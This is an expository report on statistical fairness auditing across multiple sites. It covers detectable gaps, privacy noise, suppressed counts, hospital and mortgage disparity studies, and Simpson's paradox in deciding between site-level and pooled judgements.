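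With large sites, the test can also find differences between sites that an auditor would not care about, because it compares odds ratios rather than gaps in selection rates. A site that selects 90% of one group and 80% of the other has an odds ratio of 2.25, while one that selects 55% and 45% has an odds ratio of 1.49, although both gaps are 10 points. *Generalizability Versus Situational Specificity in Adverse Impact Analysis* (Howard, Morris and Dunleavy, 2017) recommends looking at how much effects vary instead of declaring them either general or specific to a situation. An audit that followed this advice would report the spread of the site gaps as well as the test result.

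### The smallest gap a site can detect

Before calling a site fair, an auditor can calculate how large a gap would have to be for the test to find it. The *minimum detectable difference* is usually the true gap that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. With $n$ people in each group, it is approximately

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. The smallest gap the test can reliably detect is 28 points for one of the 20 employers and 6 points for the pool. At a single employer, the test would usually miss a gap twice as large as the actual one. An employer would need about 610 women and 610 men to detect an 8-point gap reliably.

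Testing many sites makes this harder. If all 20 employers treated the groups equally, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one had a significant gap at the 5% level. An auditor can guard against false alarms by setting a stricter significance level at each site, but dividing the 5% equally among 20 sites raises the minimum detectable difference from 28 points to about 39.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, calculated the minimum detectable difference for 15 patient characteristics in simulated data on 16 diseases. They measured the largest gap in error rates between any two groups. For age, the gap averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease, but the minimum was 33 points. They conclude that the audit could not distinguish a lack of disparity from a lack of data. For 12 of the 15 characteristics, the observed gap was below the minimum.

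The calculation is only a rough guide. For disability, the gap of 9.5 points was below the minimum of 17, yet it was significant for all 16 diseases. One likely reason is that Roy and colleagues based the minimum on the smallest group's positive cases, while the significance test combined three simulated sets of patients.

The formula also fails for very small groups. If a clinic refers none of its four female patients, the usual standard error for women's rate is zero, as if four patients were enough to establish that the clinic never refers women. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the ordinary large-sample method only if each group has at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all rates as equally likely and updates this with the observed counts.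 For the four women, the Bayesian method gives a 95% range of 0.5% to 52% for the referral rate.

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. When a model rejects 90% of people overall, Ferrara and colleagues find that a group needs at least 35 members before the test can show that it is at a disadvantage. In a group of exactly 35, everyone must be rejected, which would happen by chance about one time in 40. When the model rejects half of all people, a group of 10 needs at least nine rejections. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the smallest disparity detectable at a given group size the *resolution limit*.

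Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed tolerance of 10 points on the Adult and Compas datasets, using 20 different training-test splits of each. For one small group in Compas, the gap exceeded the fixed tolerance in about half the splits, but their test never found a violation. This does not show that the model treated the group fairly, because a test with little power will nearly always find no violation. For one large group in Adult, their test found a significant gap that was within the tolerance.

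*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number called *significant excess*. It is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. At one of the 20 employers, the 95% interval runs from women trailing by 27 points to women leading by 11, so the excess is zero. In the pool, the interval runs from women trailing by 12.4 points to women trailing by 3.6, so the excess is 3.6. Averaging the employers' excesses would give zero, so a server could not recover the pooled result from them.

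### Gaps near the tolerance

A statistically significant gap can still be small enough to tolerate. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, therefore test whether a disparity exceeds a stated tolerance instead of whether it differs from zero. They distinguish certifying a violation, where a false accusation is the worse error, from screening for one, where a missed violation is worse. Certification requires the lower end of a one-sided confidence interval to be above the tolerance. Their screening tests accept more false alarms near the tolerance to miss fewer violations.

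For the 20 employers together, women trail by 8 points in the observed data, and an ordinary one-sided 95% interval puts the gap at 4.3 points or more. The auditor could certify a violation if the tolerance were four points, but could say only that a gap exists if it were five.

Certifying parity is just as hard, because the whole interval must lie within the tolerance. Even if a site selected half of its women and half of its men, it would need about 770 people in each group for the 95% interval around the difference to stay within five percentage points of zero. None of the 20 employers has nearly that many, so their results establish neither parity nor a violation.

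Verdicts near the tolerance can also change for reasons unrelated to the people in the data. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares audits of the same models run with different numerical settings. Of the 17 pass-fail verdicts whose confidence interval included the five-point criterion, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. The comparison was post hoc and many of the verdicts share records, so the exact proportions may not apply elsewhere.

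### Suppressed cells

Organisations often withhold counts of only a few people, either to protect those people's privacy or because rates calculated from such small counts are unreliable. Some rules, including New York City's and Medicare's, set minimum group sizes. Withholding small counts can greatly change the pooled gap.

In the college, only 10 men applied to department A and only 10 women to department B. If each department withholds its group of 10, the remaining data contain 90 women, all at A, of whom 18 were admitted, and 90 men, all at B, of whom 72 were admitted. The pooled rates become 20% and 80%, and the gap grows from 48 points to 60. Auditors also can no longer check for parity within departments, because the remaining data cover only one group in each.

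The gap grew because suppression removed each group from the department where it was rare, which made the groups look completely separated. Suppression can also hide a gap. If a large hospital refers 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and a small clinic refers none of its 10 patients, all women, the pooled rate is 45% for women and 50% for men. Withholding the clinic's figures makes that gap disappear.

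A suppression rule based on the number of favourable decisions causes a different bias. For example, suppose 20 clinics each have 50 women and 200 men as patients, and refer both sexes at a true rate of 20%. Each clinic withholds a group's figures if it referred fewer than 11 of that group's members. On average, about 12 clinics would withhold their figures for women. The rest would be clinics that happened to refer more women than usual, so women's pooled rate would appear to be about 25%. Men's would stay at 20%, because each clinic refers about 40 men and would almost never have to withhold their figures, so the apparent five-point gap would come entirely from the suppression rule.

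If the departments publish how many people applied but withhold the small groups' admissions, an auditor can still calculate limits on the gap. Between 0 and 10 of the women at B were admitted, so the women's pooled rate is between 18% and 28%. By the same reasoning, the men's rate is between 72% and 82%. The gap is therefore between 44 and 64 points, and the true gap is 48.

Secure aggregation can avoid the problem by adding up all the counts before anyone withholds them. But if the college published the exact totals, it could not also publish department B's figures for men, because subtracting them from the totals would reveal department A's.

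### Privacy noise

*Differential privacy* limits what a published result can reveal about any one person by adding random noise. A procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two sets of records $x$ and $x'$ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results $O$,

$$P(M(x)\in O) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(x')\in O)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, including a person's record makes any result at most 1.65 times as likely as leaving it out would. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy but requires more noise.

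One person can change a count by at most 1, so the standard method for counts adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the standard deviation is about 2.8 people. If a site has 20 women and adds this noise to the number selected, its selection rate for women is typically off by about 14 percentage points.

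The noise depends on $\varepsilon$ and not on the size of the group, so it matters less in larger groups. How fast it shrinks as sites join depends on who adds it. In this table, every site has 20 women and the auditor knows that number exactly:

| Sites | Women | Error in pooled rate if each site adds noise | Error if noise is added once to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 14 points | 14 points |
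| 5 | 100 | 6.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 400 | 3.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1.4 points | 0.14 points |

When each site adds its own noise, the errors partly cancel, so the error in the pooled rate falls with the square root of the number of sites. It falls faster, in proportion to the number of sites, if a trusted server adds noise once, but that server must receive the exact total.

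Privacy noise can make sites look unequal while barely affecting the pooled gap. If a site has 20 women and 20 men with identical selection rates and adds noise to both counts, the published gap will exceed five points about three-quarters of the time. With 100 such sites, most would publish a gap above five points, while the pooled gap would stay near zero.

An auditor can allow for this by including the noise in the standard error. For the 20 employers, noise with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ on each employer's hiring counts would reduce the size of the pooled $z$ from 3.6 to 2.8, which is still significant. The size of $z$ at a single employer would fall from 0.8 to 0.6.

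Cleaning up noisy counts before adding them together can introduce a bias that more sites will not remove. Suppose 100 clinics each have 20 women and refer none of them. About half of the noisy counts will be negative. Replacing these with zero, because a clinic cannot refer fewer than zero patients, removes the negative errors but keeps the positive ones, which add an average of one referral per clinic. The total would then show about 100 referrals among 2,000 women, a rate of 5% instead of zero. If the clinics send the negative numbers unchanged, the errors largely cancel when the server adds up the counts.

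## Evidence from hospitals and lenders

Wang and colleagues chose the numbers for their two-department college so that composition accounts for the whole 48-point gap. Across real sites, composition may account for only part of a gap. Several studies of US hospitals, nursing homes and mortgage lenders measure how much of a racial gap arises within sites and how much arises because the groups use different sites.

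Almost all of this work concerns decisions by people, mostly doctors and loan officers. It is still useful for auditing models because the composition part depends on how the groups are spread across the sites as well as on the sites' rates. A hospital that buys a triage model keeps the same patients, so the site shares still apply when the model is audited, although the rates may not.

### Heart-attack treatment at 4,690 hospitals

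Barnato, Lucas and colleagues (2005), in *Hospital-Level Racial Disparities in Acute Myocardial Infarction Treatment and Outcomes*, studied 138,995 patients (130,709 white and 8,286 Black) treated for heart attacks at 4,690 hospitals in 1994 and 1995. All had Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. One thousand of the hospitals treated 85% of the Black patients but 40% of the white patients, so the dissimilarity index was at least 0.45. More than half the hospitals (2,691) treated no Black patients.

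The researchers estimated each treatment gap three times. The first estimate adjusted only for age. The second also adjusted for the patients' medical history and their condition on arrival. The third added a separate baseline rate for each hospital, which limits the comparison to Black and white patients at the same hospital. The table gives Black women's rate minus white women's in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

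| Outcome | Age only | Age and illness | Age, illness and hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reperfusion | −9.6 (−12.4 to −6.8) | −5.3 (−7.8 to −2.7) | −3.7 (−6.8 to −0.5) |
| Catheterisation within 30 days | −9.3 (−10.7 to −7.9) | −3.7 (−5.1 to −2.3) | −5.6 (−7.1 to −4.0) |
| Death within 30 days | About 0 | −3.5 (−4.6 to −2.6) | −4.4 (−6.6 to −3.2) |

Reperfusion restores blood flow to the heart, in these records usually with clot-dissolving drugs. Part of the gap in reperfusion arose because Black women tended to go to hospitals that provided it less often to all patients. Similar hospital differences accounted for the gaps in beta-blockers (a heart drug) and advice on quitting smoking, which disappeared when the analysis adjusted for hospital.

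Catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries to look for blockages, shows the opposite pattern. Black women tended to go to hospitals that performed it more often, so the pooled data understated the gap between Black and white women at the same hospital. The same set of patients can therefore produce a pooled gap that is too large for one treatment and too small for another. An auditor could not have predicted either result from the distribution of patients across hospitals alone.

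The evidence for each shift is weaker than the point estimates suggest. The confidence intervals with and without the hospital adjustment overlap for every treatment, and Barnato and colleagues relied on the direction in which the estimates moved. Because both estimates come from the same patients, a real change is possible despite the overlap, but the intervals don't establish one. It is also unclear from the data whether the differences between hospitals came from the quality of care or from poverty in the areas they served.

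The researchers also estimated that 123 fewer Black patients would have died within a year if Black patients had gone to the same hospitals as white patients, in the same proportions. That is about 1.5% of the Black patients in the study.

These figures do not match Kitagawa's formula exactly. In estimating the racial gap, a regression with a baseline for each hospital gives most weight to hospitals with many patients of both races and none to hospitals that treat only one race. Kitagawa's formula with mean weights requires a rate for each group at every site, so an auditor would have to invent a rate for Black patients at the 2,691 hospitals that had no Black patients.

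### Heart-attack deaths within and between hospitals

An auditor can work around the missing rates by estimating what white patients' death rate would have been if they had been spread across hospitals as Black patients were. This requires only white patients' death rates at the hospitals Black patients used, and almost every hospital treats some white patients. *Are Black-White Mortality Rates Converging?* (Chandra, Hoppenfeld and Skinner, 2015) makes this calculation for about four million Medicare heart-attack patients from 1993 to 2010. The hypothetical white death rate minus the actual one is the composition part. The Black death rate minus the hypothetical white one is the within-site part, weighted by Black patients' site shares.

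The table follows from their death rates, which they adjusted for age, sex and recorded illness. Positive numbers mean more deaths among Black patients, in percentage points:

| Deaths within | Period | Pooled gap | Within-site part | Composition part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1993–98 | −0.7 | −1.3 | +0.6 |
| 30 days | 1999–2005 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| 30 days | 2006–10 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
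| 90 days | 1993–98 | +0.4 | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| 90 days | 1999–2005 | +1.6 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| 90 days | 2006–10 | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| One year | 1993–98 | +2.3 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| One year | 1999–2005 | +4.0 | +2.8 | +1.2 |
| One year | 2006–10 | +3.7 | +3.0 | +0.7 |

In two of the nine rows, the within-site part and the pooled gap have opposite signs. For 90-day deaths in 1993–98, Black patients died less often than white patients at the same hospitals, on average, but more often overall. These are not strict reversals, because an average doesn't show whether every hospital had a gap in the same direction. In a third row, the pooled death rates are equal because two parts of half a point each cancel.

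The composition part is between half a point and 1.2 points in every row, while the within-site part ranges from −1.3 to +3.0. The within-site part is also less reliable, because it depends heavily on how well the researchers adjusted for illness, and their records lacked smoking status and laboratory results. Without adjustment, the within-site part for 90-day deaths in 1993–98 shrinks from −0.5 to −0.1, while the composition part changes only from 0.9 to 1.1. Chandra, Hoppenfeld and Skinner found that more detailed adjustment could explain much of the racial gap at 30 days and one year, and they had more confidence in the trends than in the gap at any one time.

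Chandra, Kakani and Sacarny (2020), in *Hospital Allocation and Racial Disparities in Health Care*, later focused on the composition part, comparing 30-day survival at 2,712 hospitals in 1995–99 and 2010–14. In the first period, Black patients went to hospitals where a typical patient's chance of survival was 0.96 percentage points lower than at white patients' hospitals, and in the second the difference was 0.29 points. Yet Black patients' actual survival rate was slightly higher than white patients' in both periods (81.7% against 81.2%, then 86.7% against 85.8%). An auditor who looked only at pooled survival would therefore have found no sign that Black patients were using worse hospitals.

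A difference of 0.96 points is about a quarter of the standard deviation in survival between hospitals, even though Black and white patients mostly went to different hospitals. In these data, the hospitals that treated many Black patients included both good and bad ones, as did those that treated few.

Where patients lived explained most of the difference in the first period. Of the 0.96 points, 44% came from Black and white patients living in different hospital markets (the regions within which patients usually travel for major surgery) and 25% from their living in different ZIP codes within the same market. The remaining 32% came from patients in the same ZIP code going to different hospitals. By the second period, the differences between markets had almost disappeared.

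The composition part shrank mainly because the hospitals that treated many Black patients improved faster than the others, which was enough to account for the whole reduction. Changes in where patients went contributed less, and an interaction between the two changes offset that contribution. The composition part can therefore fall substantially while the groups stay almost as separated across hospitals as before.

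The between-hospital difference can also change direction over time. In the 1990s, Black patients went to hospitals with slightly higher rates of catheterisation on the day of admission (0.65 points, barely distinguishable from zero). By 2010–14, they went to hospitals with lower rates (0.93 points). For beta-blockers, the difference fell from 1.7 points to 0.2. By then, hospitals prescribed them to 98.5% of patients, which left little room for hospitals to differ. An auditor who used a split from ten years earlier to correct a current pooled gap could make the estimate less accurate.

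### A study that found little difference between hospitals

*Association of Racial and Socioeconomic Disparities With Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized* (Downing, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used Medicare records for 2009–11 and reached a different conclusion. It examined deaths and readmissions within 30 days for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Black patients had lower death rates than white patients at the same hospital, by 0.6, 4.7 and 1.0 percentage points respectively, though the first difference was not significant. Their readmission rates were higher, by 4.3, 2.8 and 3.7 points.

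Hospitals that did well for their white patients also tended to do well for their Black patients. A hospital's death rate was unrelated to the share of its patients who were Black, and its readmission rate was at most weakly related. Downing and colleagues found no group of poorly performing hospitals that accounted for the gaps, so they concluded that the causes were probably common to the whole health system.

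The sample limits what the study shows about composition. To get reliable rates, the study included only hospitals with at least 25 patients in each group, which excluded between 74% and 91% of hospitals, depending on the analysis. For heart-attack deaths by race, 418 of 4,554 hospitals remained, with 29% of the admissions. The rule removed the hospitals with few or no Black patients, where a large share of white patients go, and the composition part depends on how those hospitals compare with the rest. Lowering the minimum to ten patients gave the same results, but still included no more than 40% of hospitals.

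The studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. By 2006–10, the composition part for 30-day heart-attack deaths was only about half a point, which would be hard to see in a plot of hospitals' death rates against their proportion of Black patients. Both studies also found slightly lower 30-day death rates among Black heart-attack patients than among white patients at the same hospital.

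### Nursing homes and the choice of method

In nursing homes, most of the gap in health improvement between Black and white patients seems to arise inside facilities. In *Racial Differences in Nursing Home Value Added*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2025) studied the records of 5.4 million white and 0.8 million Black Medicare patients at about 8,000 homes. They measured how much each home improved its patients' health in 30 days, using an index of how likely a patient was to be well enough to go home. The average improvement was 6.1 points for white patients and 4.1 for Black patients, and almost all of the difference arose within local markets.

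A simpler analysis of the same patients suggests that the racial gap arises partly because Black and white patients used different homes. Black patients were about 10 percentage points less likely than white patients to be back in the community after 30 days. Adjusting for health at admission reduced the gap to less than 4 points, and comparing patients at the same home reduced it substantially again. But this analysis does not account for healthier patients choosing particular homes, or for patients who leave before the 30-day assessment. Einav and colleagues corrected for the first problem by using the distance from each patient's address to nearby homes, and for the second by modelling how homes decide whom to discharge. After these corrections, most of the gap was between Black and white patients at the same home.

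If Black patients had stayed at the same homes but improved as much as white patients there, more than three-quarters of the gap within markets would have disappeared. If they had been distributed across homes as white patients were, but improved only as much as Black patients at those homes did, the gap would have shrunk by about 5%. The two figures need not add up to 100%, because they use different weights. The share of the gap due to how patients were distributed across homes is less than a quarter when calculated with white patients' improvement at each home, and about 5% when calculated with Black patients' improvement.

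### High-cost mortgages

Composition mattered much more in mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis. Bayer, Ferreira and Ross (2018), in *What Drives Racial and Ethnic Differences in High-Cost Mortgages?*, studied loans from seven metropolitan areas between 2004 and 2007. They defined a loan as high-cost if its annual rate, including closing costs, was at least three percentage points above the interest on comparable government bonds. After they adjusted for credit score and other risk factors, Black home buyers were 103% more likely than white buyers to have such a loan, and Hispanic buyers were 78% more likely. They attributed 55–65% of the increase to sorting across lenders, which can reflect borrowers' choices or unequal access to cheaper lenders.

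A working-paper version by Bayer, Ferreira and Ross, whose figures differ slightly, shows how the gaps changed as they added controls. These are the differences from white buyers in the chance of a high-cost loan, in percentage points:

| Controls | Black buyers | Hispanic buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data on borrower, loan and neighbourhood | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Also down payment, credit score and debts | 9.1 | 6.8 |
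| Also extra risk factors for borrowers with low credit scores | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| Also the lender | 3.6 | 2.4 |

About 8.7% of white buyers had a high-cost loan, so the gaps that remained between buyers at the same lender were considerable. The gaps were smaller among homeowners who refinanced, but controlling for the lender reduced them by similar proportions, from 4.3 to 1.9 percentage points for Black borrowers and from 1.4 to 0.5 for Hispanic borrowers.

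To find out which lenders were responsible, the researchers measured how often each lender's borrowers later received foreclosure notices, after adjusting for the borrowers' recorded risks. This measure accounted for 74% of the part of the Black–white gap that the choice of lender explained, and 91% of the equivalent part for Hispanic buyers. The result was almost the same when they used only white borrowers to calculate foreclosure risk, which suggests that these lenders made risky loans to customers of every group.

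Most of the unequal treatment within lenders also occurred at the high-risk lenders, so both parts of the gap came largely from the same companies. An auditor who reported only that composition accounted for most of the gap would miss this.

The split applies to the cost of loans that lenders granted, but it may not apply to applications they rejected. Bayer and colleagues cite an earlier study of mortgage applications in Boston, which compared applicants to the same lender and found a racial gap of 8 percentage points in rejections, where the rejection rate was 10%. The mortgage data are also incomplete. Bayer and colleagues could match only about half of the federal loan records to property records, and they could not see whether a borrower had taken a loan that required no proof of income.

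*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) reports that lenders in New York State denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages in 2022. Black applicants had lower incomes and larger loans relative to home value, and lived in neighbourhoods where 58% of residents belonged to minorities, compared with 27% for white applicants. These comparisons cover borrowers and neighbourhoods but not lenders, so they do not show how much of the 7.5-point gap arose because the two groups applied to different lenders. The underlying federal records name each lender, so an auditor could calculate this.

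### Models tested at real sites

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an audit of a model. The researchers trained models to predict deaths in intensive care, using 106,488 records from 82 US hospitals. They then used a conformal method to turn each prediction into a set of outcomes that should contain the true one 90% of the time. The groups were defined by whether a particular measurement, such as urine output, was on record, not by race or sex, but the results on pooling would apply to any groups.

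The researchers compared a single threshold for all patients with a separate threshold for each group. They judged both by how far the worst-served group was from the 90% target. In the pooled test data, separate thresholds reduced this distance from 4.0 points to 2.1 for a logistic regression, from 2.9 to 1.7 for a neural network, and from 2.9 to 2.6 for a model built from decision trees. When the researchers evaluated each hospital separately, the improvements shrank for the logistic regression and the neural network, and for the decision-tree model separate thresholds did worse than a single one.

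Pooling gives more weight to hospitals where a group is common, which accounts for the reversal in the decision-tree model. It also lets opposite errors cancel, which explains most of the lost improvement for the other two models. The reversal is modest evidence, because the decision-tree model's pooled improvement was only 0.3 points and its confidence interval included zero.

Federated experiments on demographic groups rarely use real sites. In *FedFACT*, Zhang and colleagues drew the mix of groups at each site from a probability distribution. Researchers can use such a split to test a correction method, but not to learn how large the composition part usually is, because they choose how uneven the sites are.

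*FairFed* (2021) includes a more natural division of US census records, with each state as one participant. The model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the groups were white and non-white people. White people made up 26% of the records in Hawaii and 96% in Vermont. When each state reweighted its own data to balance the groups, the shared model was less fair than one trained without any correction. Corrections applied separately at each site can therefore make the shared model less fair when real populations differ this much.

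The insurance data that Duan and colleagues divided by state provide both an average gap within states and a pooled gap. These two numbers are not enough to calculate the composition part, because the average includes only the size of each state's gap and not which group it favoured. States are also a poor substitute for organisations, since one state contains many hospitals and lenders that may differ from one another.

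*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) identifies the lack of naturally divided datasets as a problem for the whole field and suggests collecting records from several hospitals, banks or social media platforms. To measure the composition part for a model, such a dataset would need to record that model's decisions at many organisations, with counts for each demographic group at each one. The hospital and mortgage studies had similarly detailed data on decisions made by people. None of them covers hiring, where employers already use shared screening tools and auditors would need the same counts from each employer.

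## When to judge each site and when to judge the pool

The mortgage studies attribute more than half of a racial gap in costs to the choice of lender, but they do not settle who is responsible for that part. The best-known dispute of this kind is over graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) analysed 12,763 applications to 101 departments. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women.

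### What the Berkeley figures showed

If the university had admitted women at its overall rate, it would have admitted 277 more of them. But when Bickel and colleagues checked the 85 departments they could test, only four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a total shortfall of 26 women. Six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, a total shortfall of 64 men.

Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. They made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering. Based on the published figures, 1,771 women would have been admitted at the university's overall rate. If each department had admitted women at its own overall rate, 1,434 would have been admitted, or 337 fewer. The departments actually admitted 1,494 women, 60 more than that. The shortfall of 277 against the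 university's overall rate is therefore 337 from where women applied, minus 60 from how departments treated them.

The 60 extra women amount to a small but statistically significant bias in women's favour. In the four previous years there was no significant difference in either direction. But over the five years combined, two departments admitted fewer women than chance would easily explain, even allowing for the number of departments tested, and one of them admitted 29% fewer than expected. The analysis also assumes that women and men who applied to the same department were equally qualified. Bickel and colleagues did not test this assumption because they saw enormous practical difficulties in doing so.

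There is less evidence about why women applied to the departments that were harder to enter. Departments that were easier to enter tended to require more mathematics, which fewer women had studied. Students in the humanities and social sciences also took longer to finish, which left fewer places for new ones. Bickel and colleagues concluded that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded, poorly funded fields with worse job prospects. This is a plausible interpretation, but admissions records don't include applicants' reasons. Bickel and colleagues did not conclude that women had simply preferred those fields, and they warned that fair admissions were not evidence of fairness elsewhere in education.

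### Why the numbers cannot choose the table

Pearl argues that no statistical test can determine whether an analyst should trust the separate tables or the combined one. Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick had shown in 1981 that either can be the right choice for identical data, depending on how the data arose.

The counts from the two-department college illustrate this if we treat them as results from a drug trial. Of 100 patients on an old drug, 26 recover, and of 100 on a new one, 74 do. The patients fall into two categories, with recovery rates of 20% and 80% whichever drug they take. Suppose the categories are severe and mild illness before treatment, and doctors gave the new drug mostly to mild cases. Then the new drug is no better than the old one, and the separate tables give the right comparison. Now suppose doctors assigned the drugs at random, and the categories are high and low blood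 pressure a week later. Then the new drug works by lowering blood pressure, so the combined table gives the right comparison, and the drug raises recovery from 26% to 74%.

Pearl's *back-door criterion* gives a rule for estimating the full effect of one thing on another. Under this rule, an analyst compares within categories if the supposed cause does not affect the categories, and if comparing this way blocks every path that links cause and outcome through something that influences the cause. Sometimes neither the pooled table nor the table split by category gives the right answer, because an unrecorded factor influences both the cause and the outcome.

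Adding more categories does not safeguard against a misleading result. In Pearl's illustration, students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades than non-smokers of the same age, and higher grades than non-smokers of the same age and similar parental income. An audit's finding could also reverse repeatedly if it divides people by site, then by job, then by year.

### Three ways a site can be involved

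A site can be a common cause of group membership and outcome. This is unusual for sex or ethnicity, which a hospital cannot alter, but auditors also compare other groups. In the intensive-care study by You and colleagues, the groups were patients with and without a recorded measurement such as urine output. A hospital's routines affect whether staff record the measurement and may also affect how many patients die. An auditor wants to remove the association this creates between measurement and death, and comparing patients within each hospital does so.

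A site can also be a step between group and outcome, as at Berkeley, where being a woman affected which department an applicant chose and the department affected her chance of admission. Comparing within departments removes the effect of sex that runs through that choice, which is a mistake under Pearl's rule if one wants the full effect of sex on admission. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that judgements about discrimination often require only part of the effect. Its example is a Black job candidate who lacks a qualification because of earlier discrimination. To decide whether this employer discriminated, one asks whether she would have been more likely to get the job if she had been white with the same qualifications. Philosophers and statisticians call this part of the effect the *natural direct effect*. At Berkeley, it is reasonable to ask about the direct effect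 of sex on a department's decision, using the separate tables, or about its full effect on admission across the university, using the combined table, but the answers differ.

For ethnicity and neighbourhood, it can be hard to tell a common cause from an intermediate step, because both can produce identical hospital counts. If two communities happened to settle near different hospitals generations ago, the settlement pattern explains why ethnicity and hospital are associated, and comparing within hospitals removes the effect of a coincidence. If landlords and lenders kept one community out of certain districts, ethnicity helped determine which hospital people used, and the same comparison removes a consequence of discrimination.

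Even when only the direct effect matters, a comparison within sites can mislead if something unrecorded affects both who applies and who succeeds. Suppose women with average qualifications do not apply to an employer. Its 100 female applicants are all highly qualified, but only half of its 100 male applicants are. It hires 60 of the women, and it hires 45 of the 50 highly qualified men and 15 of the other 50. Both sexes are hired at a rate of 60%, so the site passes the audit. Yet a highly qualified man had a 90% chance of being hired, compared with 60% for an equally qualified woman.

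Finally, people may be at a site because of both their group and their need. For example, a specialist heart centre in a city and a clinic elsewhere might serve 1,000 patients from the city and 1,000 from the countryside, with 200 in each group seriously ill. Both sites operate on 80% of serious cases and 10% of mild ones. All the serious cases go to the centre, as do 400 mild cases from the city but no mild cases from the countryside. The centre therefore operates on 33% of its city patients and 80% of its rural ones, while the pooled rate is 24% for both groups. Comparing the groups within sites creates a 47-point gap at the centre without removing any unfairness. The gap arises because the rural patients there are much sicker than the city patients.

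The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a real case where sorting people by a result of their performance is similarly misleading. Between 1992 and 2002, American students' average verbal score on the SAT, a university entrance test, rose from 501 to 516, but it fell within every band of school grades. Schools graded more generously over time, so the best students in each band moved up to the next, which lowered the average of the band they left.

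### Gaps that an accurate model leaves behind

Comparing error rates has another problem, which would remain even if everyone attended one hospital. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually perform differently for groups whose circumstances differ. An audit that calculates a model's performance separately for each group may therefore be wrong to treat any difference as a sign of unfairness.

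Suppose every scan shows either a clear or a faint sign of disease. Among patients with a clear sign, 80% need treatment, and among those with a faint sign, 30% do. These rates are the same for women and men, and the model refers everyone with a clear sign and no one else. A clear sign appears in 100 of 200 women and 50 of 200 men. The model therefore refers 80 of the 110 women who need treatment (73%) and 40 of the 85 men who do (47%). It fails equal opportunity by 26 points, although it treats patients with the same scan result alike.

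An auditor can check for this explanation by reweighting the men so that clear and faint signs are as common among them as among women. Both rates are then 73%. If a gap remained, the scan's meaning might differ between the sexes, and in that case a model that ignored sex would be less accurate than it could be. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting such weighted comparisons alongside the ordinary ones and stating the causal assumptions. A federated audit still needs to compare women and men with the same scan, even if it compares them within each hospital, because a hospital's female and male patients may differ in their scans too.

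The warning about selection is harder to act on. If how patients enter the records depends on both their outcome and their group or symptoms, a model can look well calibrated for every group in the records and still be wrong for the people it will serve. This can't be detected from the records alone. The analysis also rests on the assumption that accurate prediction serves patients' interests. When past outcomes reflect discrimination, predicting them accurately can perpetuate it.

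### Holding each site to its own decisions

Those who favour site results argue that an organisation should answer for what it controls. A hospital controls whom it refers but not who lives nearby. If department A in the two-department college had to close the pooled gap on its own by admitting more women, it would have to admit 66 of its 90 female applicants (73%) while still admitting only 2 of its 10 men (20%). A man rejected by A would have a fair complaint, and the department would be making up for a pattern of applications it did not cause. In Duan and colleagues' insurance experiment, limiting only the pooled gap increased the average gap within states, which suggests that this danger also exists outside invented examples.

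Penalties based on the pooled figure can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Bickel and colleagues noted that federal regulators who saw only Berkeley's totals would have felt justified in withholding research money. Much of that money supported graduate students, including women in the sciences.

Critics can correctly answer that, with a suitable division into sites, an audit can attribute any gap to composition. Suppose an employer hires 20 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men. If the audit groups applicants by whether they were hired or rejected, the selection rate is 100% for both sexes in the first group and 0% for both in the second, so the whole 40-point gap counts as composition. Nobody would publish that audit, but an employer might do something similar by auditing bonuses within each job grade after promoting mostly men to the grades with large bonuses.

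Only some divisions into sites should count. The sites should exist before the decisions under audit and make those decisions separately, and the audited organisation should not have used the division to put one group in the less favourable places. Berkeley's departments meet these conditions reasonably well, but the job grades do not, because the employer chose who entered them. An auditor would therefore have to examine promotions as well as bonuses.

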